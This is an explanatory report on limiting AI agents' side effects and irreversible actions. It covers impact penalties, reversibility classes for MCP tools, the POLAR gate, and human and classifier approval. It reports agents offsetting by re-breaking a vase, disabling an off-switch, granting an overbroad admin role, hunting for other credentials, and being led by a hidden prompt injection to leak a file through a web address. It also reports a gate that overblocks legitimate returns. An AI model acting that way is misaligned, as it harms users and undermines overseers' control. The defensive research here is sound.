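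The inaction baseline removes the problem by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, an agent trained with discounted relative reachability put the vase back on the belt to break, because the penalty applied to that departure. This behaviour is called offsetting. The agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

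Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the present only with what would have happened if it had skipped its last action. Each action is penalized only once, so the agent has no reason to undo its effects later. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still whole one step later, even if it will break when it falls off the end. To account for these effects, the agent can simulate what would follow if it did nothing from then on, both with and without that action.

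Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate a gap in this remedy in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door again. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The inaction baseline would provide one, which is why Krakovna and colleagues recommend it here.

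Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. People want the agent to close the door but not to return the vase because of the purpose of each task, and a formula based only on reachable states doesn't contain that information.

Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. If a driving agent does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills anyway, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

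### Keeping other goals within reach

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how well the agent can pursue other goals, rather than which states it can reach. They argued that a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designer meant to specify. An agent that protects its ability to pursue a range of goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one without knowing what it is.

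The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total discounted reward it could collect for that goal by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The penalty is

the sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where the no-op is doing nothing for one step. The agent divides this by its total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, multiplies by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box gridworld.

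The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. This matters when an agent can disable its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down can pursue almost no goals, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty for losses alone does not discourage this, and relative reachability failed the off-switch test. Using the absolute difference penalizes disabling the switch heavily because it is a large change. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in their paper on relative reachability, is that the agent is also penalized for changes that people would welcome.

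Even the absolute difference works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.996, so that staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, doing nothing at the first is still worth 249, because it can disable the switch at the second. The penalty for acting at once is therefore only 1, but it rises to 250 if the agent compares disabling the switch with continuing to do nothing until shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the full method passed all five gridworld tests, while a version that could not simulate the future disabled the switch.

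These worlds had at most dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a far larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. It concluded that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work there. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. They measured side effects as disturbance to green cells, which the task reward ignored, and compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

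| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In two of the tasks, removing red cells and building among more green ones, agents given a crude penalty for every changed cell did less damage than AUP agents but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty usually wandered about and earned nothing. AUP did much better there, which is the best evidence for it, since most real environments change by themselves. However, the main comparison used the levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. When Turner and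 colleagues raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Preparing for tasks nobody has set yet

Krakovna's 2020 paper starts from a plain reason for disliking side effects: someone may want to use the same surroundings for something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The method gives the agent extra reward for the tasks it could still do once it finishes:

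extra reward = β × the sum over future tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ is close to 1 if the agent could complete it quickly and 0 if it could not complete it. Each future task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. To avoid interference, the agent gets credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. In worlds without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

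Rewarding an agent for reversibility is a special case of rewarding it for staying able to do future tasks, where the only future task is to return to the start. If the agent's current task requires breaking an egg, it can't return to the start afterwards, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two rewards in five gridworlds. In the coin games, the agent collects coins that are blocked by boxes, and the coins vanish when collected, so the task requires irreversible steps. The figures are the average number of unwanted effects per attempt.

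| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-box coin game | Three-box coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward prevented the broken vase, where the agent had a fully reversible route, but had no effect in the last three worlds. The same problem affects the rule for sorting failures. If a company puts all irreversible changes into one class and the agent's job requires some of them, the class doesn't separate the required changes from the harmful ones. The future-task method does better, but in a game with three boxes its exact version ran out of memory and its approximate version left about a third of the side effects.

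### Learning reversibility from the order of events

All these measures require some estimate of what the agent could reach or achieve. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses a signal that is easier to obtain. The method takes pairs of events from recordings of an agent's behaviour and trains a classifier to predict which came first, without human labels or a map of the environment. If an agent wanders between a kitchen and a hall, each comes first about half the time, so the classifier's best estimate is a probability of 0.5. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so for that pair the probability approaches 1. An agent can then avoid actions that score above a chosen threshold.

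The order of events is only a proxy for reversibility. If a robot always switches on a lamp when it starts work and the recording ends before anyone switches it off, switching on the lamp will look irreversible. And if no vase has ever broken in the recordings, the classifier cannot learn from them that vases can break.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combined a similar estimate with a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out badly. In two benchmark environments, the combination reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99% and earned roughly 55 to 66% more reward than ordinary learning. Most of the benefit came from the rollback, which a simulator can always supply but a company's email system can't. The order-based estimate helped in some settings and did harm when the agent used it alone. The result is therefore better evidence for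 the value of an undo function than for the agent's ability to recognise irreversible actions.

### Harm that an impact measure misses

Some harms leave every later option open. Suppose the customer-service agent locks a thousand people out of their accounts for an afternoon and then restores access. Every state is then as reachable as before, so a measure that compares only the final state with the baseline gives a penalty of zero, even though the customers went an afternoon without access.

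The confidential email is a harder case. If the state description covers only the company's own database, sending the file changes nothing in it. The agent can still reach every state and pursue every goal in the description, so neither relative reachability nor AUP would penalize the leak. To catch it, someone would have to think of leaks in advance and include what outsiders know. An impact measure can protect things that nobody listed as valuable, but only if they appear in the state description.

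People also have to judge how much weight, β, to give the penalty. In the relative reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. An operator in a new setting has no such measure. The 2020 paper used the largest β that still let the agent do its task. This method is more practical, but it requires training the agent repeatedly where its mistakes do no damage.

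### From gridworlds to language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model works with bookings, files and messages, and nobody can list all the states those could be in. A penalty in training also may not do what its designers intended. Turner, in a post also titled *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later called it a misconception to treat rewards as specifying an agent's goals. On this view, rewards shape the computations a model learns, and a penalty for side effects need not produce a model that aims to avoid them.

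Recent work mostly applies the idea as a check on each action instead of during training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the structure of AUP but accepts any scoring function in place of the learned Q-values. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use instead of fixing it in advance. This gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur, though the guarantee's usefulness depends on the quality of the scores.

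*POLAR* applies reversibility more directly. For each area of business, a person writes down how every tool that changes something can be undone. Declared classes of this kind are now common for tool calls, but here they feed a search. Before a call runs, the system works backwards through the proposed steps and looks for an action that would undo each one. Then it scores every undo step:

- An exact inverse scores its weight, a number up to 1 that expresses the author's confidence in the entry.
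- An inverse that works only under some condition scores its weight if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores its weight multiplied by (1 − loss), where the loss might stand for a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 10%, a compensating action scores 0.81 and just passes. If the same sequence also contains a step with outside effects, its score is 0 and the gate blocks the whole sequence. The search produces a recovery plan that a person can inspect. The search does not run the plan, so an entry that is wrong about how to undo something can let a harmful call through.

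Kang, Cho and colleagues built the system and tested it on simulated customer-service tasks with six language models. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business area. The table shows how much the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when they added the gate.

| Model | Airline score without the gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
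| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The gate improved eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it helped the four weaker models and made the two stronger ones worse, so there is little reason to expect it to help more capable models. The threshold also mattered a lot for airline tasks. In a separate logged run, among airline decisions with at least one candidate to score, 37% had a candidate that reached 0.80 and only 18% had one that reached 0.85.

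Even the airline gains may not have come from reversibility. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers left only exact inverses in the system. The airline list contains none, so the gate blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so a gate that blocks almost every change may raise its score without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

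The retail losses arose because *POLAR* blocked ordinary customer requests, most often returns and exchanges of delivered goods. It blocked 253 of these calls for gpt-oss-120B alone. The list marks them as having effects outside the system, so they score 0, but a return can be impossible to undo and still be exactly what the customer wants. The system also has a setting that asks the customer to confirm an action instead of refusing it, but the surviving records were too inconsistent for the researchers to report whether this worked better.

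## Classifying an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

*POLAR* searches for a way to undo each call as the agent proposes it. In Waghmare and Sufi's simpler method, someone classifies each tool in advance by how reversible its effects are, and software looks up the class before a call runs. Their scheme covers tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Under MCP, a program called a server offers the agent a set of tools, such as one that sends email. The scheme has five classes.

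| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent. | Act. |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state. | Act, then notify someone. |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded cost. | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance. |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. | Ask every time. |
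| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it. | Never act without explicit permission. |

R3 also includes every change to access rights and passwords. Dayos, by contrast, lets its agent handle access requests without approval.

R1 has the strictest definition, since it lets an agent change things without asking. A call belongs there only if it meets three requirements:

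- A version history or a copy made before the call holds the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The PocketOS deletion would not have qualified as reversible, because only Railway could restore the surviving copies. Similarly, an audit log that holds every old value may not make a change reversible if the agent has no permission to write those values back.

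The requirement about outsiders puts any message meant for them in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. An operator with good backups may lower the class of other actions, but not of a disclosure. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. They conclude that the only general remedy is to control whether and when outsiders can see such an offer.

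Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for notifications that a change sends as a side effect, and judge the call by whether someone can reverse the change itself. An edit to a calendar entry could be R1 even if it automatically emails everyone invited. This exception is in tension with the rule on disclosure, and they acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

### From a tool call to a class

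Each tool has a base class that reflects the most serious thing it can do. Rules can lower the class when the agent uses the tool more narrowly. For example, a tool that runs any database command might be R4 in general but R0 for one simple kind of query. The rule has to match a form known to be safe rather than look for dangerous words, because even a command that starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can trigger a function that changes something.

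If no rule matches, the call keeps its base class. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. An unclassified tool is R4, so the agent has to ask before using it, unless a trusted supplier has described the tool's behaviour.

An operator can also lower an action's class by arranging for a copy to be made before each call. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the software must receive confirmation that the copy exists. When Waghmare and Sufi made the copying fail in a test, the system returned the edit to R4 and withheld it every time. But the software doesn't make the copy itself or check that anyone can restore it.

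The customer-service agent's four failures would fall into these classes:

| Call | Class in the usual setting | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Save a reply as a draft | R1 | R4 if it overwrites a colleague's draft and no copy exists |
| Update a customer's record | R1 if the storage keeps old versions that the agent can restore | R3 if only an administrator can restore the backup, R4 if there is no backup |
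| Delete the database and its backups | R4 | R3 if staff have a tested copy elsewhere |
| Email a confidential file to outsiders | R4 | Nothing, once it has gone |

Updating a record can therefore be R1, R3 or R4, even with the same tool and command, depending on how the record is stored. A company that turns off version history should also change the class it assigns to these updates.

Like *POLAR*, the classes cannot distinguish a mistaken call from a correct one. Every email to a customer is R4, even one that correctly says a parcel has shipped, so a customer-service agent would need permission for nearly every reply.

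The classes also assume that each call succeeds as requested. If an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before it gets a confirmation, it does not know whether the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov point out that paying again could pay the bill twice, while asking for a refund could refund money that was never paid. The agent needs a way to check whether the payment happened before it can safely compensate for it.

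### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 servers. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all the R1 and R2 tools, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence.

| Draft class | Tools | Share of all tools | Tools Sufi rated | Same class on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
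| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 |

Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. The sample overstates the disagreement across the whole collection because it contains so many R1 and R2 tools. Weighting the results by the number of tools in each class would give agreement of about 74%.

The disagreement over R1 matters more than that average. The review kept just one of the 31 tools in R1 and moved the other 30 to classes that need approval, while mostly confirming the classes at either end. If the review is right, almost none of the tools that change something are safe to use without approval. But Sufi coauthored the scheme, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings proposed by an AI system. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change. The review is good evidence that the definitions leave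 room for disagreement, but not that either set of labels is correct.

Tool makers can supply their own labels. In MCP, they can use four optional yes-or-no hints to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. MCP treats a tool with no hints as making destructive changes and reaching outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, warns that a malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and then use it to delete files. Programs should rely on hints only from servers they trust, and use technical restrictions where they need a guarantee.

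Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that reaches outside systems becomes R4. The remaining tools become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not. No combination of hints gives R2, because none of the hints covers compensation.

Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 had a different class under the hints than under the draft labels. For 61 of them, the difference would change whether the agent needed approval. The hints would let the agent freely use 20 tools that need approval under the draft labels, including 14 in R4, and would require approval for 41 tools that don't need it under the draft labels. These figures are not error rates for the hints, because the draft labels are themselves doubtful.

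Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on remote MCP servers in July 2026 and found no hints on 26%. But one publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, all with every hint filled in, and without that publisher the share rises to 47%. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers that run on the user's machine and found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server in that sample had hints on either all of its tools or none.

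Even a correct hint often has no effect. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of 41 programs that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to how the program handled an ordinary call under its default settings. A company that wants to sort actions by reversibility will have to check its tools itself and make sure its software uses the result.

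### When one harmless call follows another

The customer-service agent can leak a confidential file by reading it and then opening a web page, even though neither action changes anything. A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the site receives the address. An attacker could cause the leak with a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a customer's email that leads the agent to read the file and put its contents in the address.

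The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Model Context Protocol cites Willison and concludes that nobody can judge whether an email search tool is safe without knowing the agent's other tools.

Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a session guard, which, once the agent has read data, classifies any call that could send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in simulated office and customer-service tasks. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack. The attack succeeded in 47, and in 29 of those they could link the success to a particular action. They then counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent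 to ask for approval.

| When the agent must ask | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Before every change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| By class, with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| By class, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

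The session guard caught all 29 attack actions, including 11 that the simple rule missed, but it caught those 11 only because it treated web pages as a way for data to escape. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening a page as ordinary reading, the classes caught no more than the simple rule. A rule that asked before every change and applied the same caution to web pages would presumably have done as well as the full scheme.

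The classes also failed to reduce the number of requests for permission. In theory they should, because an agent can make R1 changes without asking, but only 15 of the 59 additions to files qualified for a saved copy that would make them R1, and only one of those 15 was in a harmless run. About 85% of the successful harmless runs would have stopped at least once to ask. The test cannot show what would have happened next, because nobody was there to answer and the recordings continued as if the agent had never asked.

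### Undoing one change can destroy another

For a call in R1, someone should also test the undo procedure. Earlier tests with text files showed that restoring a saved copy can erase a colleague's later edits. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of files, and in the SQLite database.

| The agent's action | Attempt to undo it | Result |
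|---|---|---|
| Saves a new version in Git | Go back one version | This worked in the ordinary case. During an unfinished merge of two lines of work, it restored the files but lost the record of the merge. |
| Saves a version, then a colleague saves another | Go back one version | This removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. |
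| Creates a database table | Delete the table | This worked for a plain table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. |
| Creates a table, then a colleague adds a row | Delete the table | The database matched its starting state, but the colleague's row was gone. |
| Changes a value in a row | Write back the saved value, unless the row has changed since | This restored the value. If a colleague had changed the same row, their value stayed. |

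The deleted row is the most worrying result, because an operator who compared the database before and after would conclude that the repair had worked. A good test of an undo procedure checks both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

A simple precaution is to refuse an automatic undo if anything has changed since the agent acted. This protected the colleague's work in both the Git and the table tests, but left the agent's mistake for a person to deal with. An action can therefore be R1 when the agent takes it and R3 an hour later. This is likely to happen often in a company whose staff constantly edit the same records.

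Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for problems, so the results do not show how often undo fails in practice. They tried 16 Git and SQLite scenarios with two sample texts each, and had people and agents make changes one after the other. The results still show that one class per tool is not always enough. For example, the draft list puts closing a browser tab in R3, although some browsers could restore the unsaved text.

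### Measuring a whole task

*Revisable by Design* uses reversibility classes for a different purpose, which is to work out how much of its work an agent can still adapt when the user changes their mind partway through. It has four classes: actions that change nothing, reversible actions with an exact inverse, compensable actions and irreversible actions. The paper calls the first class "idempotent", which is misleading because the word usually describes any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or repeatedly. Deleting a file is idempotent in this usual sense, even though it changes something.

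The two schemes classify email differently. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. Each classification makes sense for its scheme's purpose. A correction is enough if the user has moved a dinner outdoors, but it can't undo the leak of a file. A company that borrows a list of classes should therefore check what kind of failure the list was designed for.

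For a whole task T, *Revisable by Design* defines a reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible ÷ all tools available for the task

If the customer-service agent has eight tools and six of them only read data or make reversible changes, the ratio is 0.75. An operator can calculate the ratio before the agent starts, so it is useful for comparing two sets of tools for the same job. But it doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. Adding eight more tools for reading data would raise the ratio to 0.875, even if the agent still sent just as many emails.

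The paper also infers that an agent taking n steps will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. For the agent with eight tools, that would be at least 25 such actions in 100 steps. The inference holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least in proportion to their number. An agent that reads 99 records and sends one email, for example, takes only one such action.

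In the paper's tests, an agent planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools, and the user changed the instructions just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action. A method called the Revision Absorber went back only as far as the earliest such action that conflicted with the new instructions. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over, and the results were about equally good. Classifying actions this way can therefore help an agent decide how much work to redo, as well as when to ask.

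The ratio itself was a weaker predictor of quality. With the Revision Absorber, quality on a five-point scale fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1 to 3.06 at 0.75 and 2.84 at 0.5, then rose slightly to 2.92 at 0.25. Difficulty in undoing actions cannot explain the whole decline, because even an agent that knew the final instructions from the start fell from 3.89 to 3.36 with less reversible tools.

### How common irreversible actions are

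About a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's collection are R4, but agents may use them rarely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the best available figure for actual use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its public API, and its model Claude judged each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the calls.

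A figure this small is sensitive to labelling errors. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the other calls as irreversible, most of the 0.8% would be mistakes. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be twice as high. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the customers' calls.

Claude also judged each call separately, so the figure would exclude leaks caused by a sequence of calls that each look harmless. Some of the calls may have been part of simulations or safety tests, which would make the real number of irreversible effects smaller.

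Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit and test the same files many times before anything becomes final. The 0.8% figure is probably too low for customer-service agents. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, most of which were customer-service tasks, about 22% of calls fell in R2 or above. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because R2 and above includes compensable actions.

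The share may also have changed since Anthropic collected its data in late 2025 and early 2026. Stein (2026) estimated from downloads that tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use between November 2024 and February 2026 (*How are AI agents used?*). Much of that growth came from general tools that let an agent control a browser or a computer. These are hard to classify in advance, because a mouse click can open a menu or confirm a payment.

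Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company whose agents make 100,000 calls a day would have 800 irreversible calls daily. If one in a thousand of those were harmful, as in the earlier cost examples, the company would face about 290 harmful irreversible actions a year. An approval step that stopped 89% of them would still let about 32 through.

Approval is affordable when only a small share of calls are irreversible. At $2 each, approving 800 calls costs $1,600 a day, while approving all 100,000 would cost $200,000. But this saving depends on accurate classification. If the classifier found all 800 irreversible calls but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would add 992 unnecessary requests. More than half of the requests employees reviewed would then be for reversible calls, which would give them a reason to stop reading carefully.

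## Stopping irreversible actions before they run

A company that knows which of its agent's calls it could not undo still has to stop the harmful ones. The six main ways to do this differ in how much they depend on correct judgement just before the agent acts. Withholding a permission needs no judgement at that point, and fixed denials need little. Delays and approvals rely on people, and the last two methods rely on a model, either a separate classifier or the agent itself. Methods that rely less on judgement tend to block more useful work.

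### Withholding the ability to act

The customer-service agent can't delete the database if its account has no permission to delete anything. A sandbox restricts the agent's whole environment. The agent runs programs in an isolated space from which it can't reach the company's live systems, so even a command that erases everything there does little harm.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident involving auto mode, a setting in the company's coding agent that has a classifier review commands instead of the user. Someone at the company asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch. If the agent's own account had lacked permission to grant administrative roles, the attempt would have failed even without the classifier.

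This protection takes upkeep and can block useful work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The customer-service agent never needs to delete the database, so the company loses nothing by withholding that permission. But the agent has to send email to answer customers, so the company can only narrow that permission, such as by blocking attachments and limiting the agent to the address on the customer's record.

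OpenAI (2025) recommended a similar narrowing in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The user and the agent agree on a scope, which must include a stop time and can include a spending limit and a list of allowed tools. The scope is structured so that the platform can enforce it.

This kind of barrier fails when the agent has more access than anyone intended. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began looking for other credentials, which could have belonged to a different task. A company therefore has to check which credentials its agent could find, as well as the access it has granted the agent.

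### Fixed denials and delays

A fixed denial always refuses one type of action, even if the user asks for it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, puts its rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools, where software applies them before a call can run. A fixed denial will occasionally block a legitimate action. For example, if the agent may never send contracts outside the company, an employee has to send them, which takes a minute.

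Some denials take more judgement to enforce than others. Software can enforce "no email to addresses outside the customer list" by comparing addresses, but to enforce "no confidential information leaves the company" it has to recognise confidential information. Auto mode has a hard denial that requires this kind of judgement. Its classifier may never approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule has no exceptions, but the classifier still has to recognise the leak, and in an earlier test by Anthropic it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

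A delay lets the agent act but postpones the effect so that someone can cancel it. The company's email system might hold each of the agent's messages for ten minutes before sending it, and staff could stop a leak in that time if they looked. Suppose they notice half of the wrong emails within an hour and go on noticing the rest at the same rate. A ten-minute delay would then stop about 11% of the wrong emails and a four-hour delay about 94%. Few customers will wait four hours for a reply, so delays suit deletions much better than emails.

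If nobody responds, a delayed action goes ahead, while an action that needs approval stays blocked. AWS warns that approvals with no time limit can stall an agent indefinitely, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. For most deletions, the safe default is to refuse.

### Asking a person

A human reviewer can stop any action they recognise as harmful, including one that nobody wrote a rule for. Reviewing actions takes time and attention, and people seem to run out of attention first. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its earlier account gave 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they read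 plans more closely. But they may also reject a plan because they want something else.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that the prompts wear them out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (text instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or the prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automatic gate, even an imperfect one, many of these users would in practice have no gate.

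Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, in a study where 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The auto mode classifier then judged the same commands.

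| | Person approved | Person blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| **Total** | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many, therefore seems real. But it explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers missed about 83%. A company therefore probably can't make approval reliable just by reserving it for the small share of calls that are irreversible.

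The table also shows that the two gates together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, rather than six.

The earlier cost examples assumed that an employee's approval stops 89% of harmful actions. If it stops 13.6%, requiring approval for emails with confidential files would reduce the average cost per action from $100 to about $88, instead of to $13.

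Real reviewers may do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose by approving. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. It also published no false-alarm rates from this study, so the results don't show how much harmless work either reviewer would have blocked.

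Better approval requests might help. AWS recommends showing reviewers the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. An automatic filter should first remove clear violations, so that people see only the ambiguous cases. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

### Asking a classifier

Auto mode follows the reversibility rule fairly closely. Calls that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because users can inspect them afterwards through version control. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless the user has allowed them with a narrow rule.

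The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, a slower stage reasons about the call before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Overeager actions missed | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked |
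|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage cut false alarms by about 95% but let more dangerous actions through. A company could use reversibility to decide which calls go through the fast filter alone and which also go through the second stage. If its agents make 100,000 calls a day, using the fast filter alone would block about 8,500 harmless ones, too many to be practical. If only the 800 or so irreversible calls skipped the second stage, the same rate would produce about 68 false alarms a day among them. The true number would probably be higher, because a harmless deletion looks more like a harmful action than an ordinary call does.

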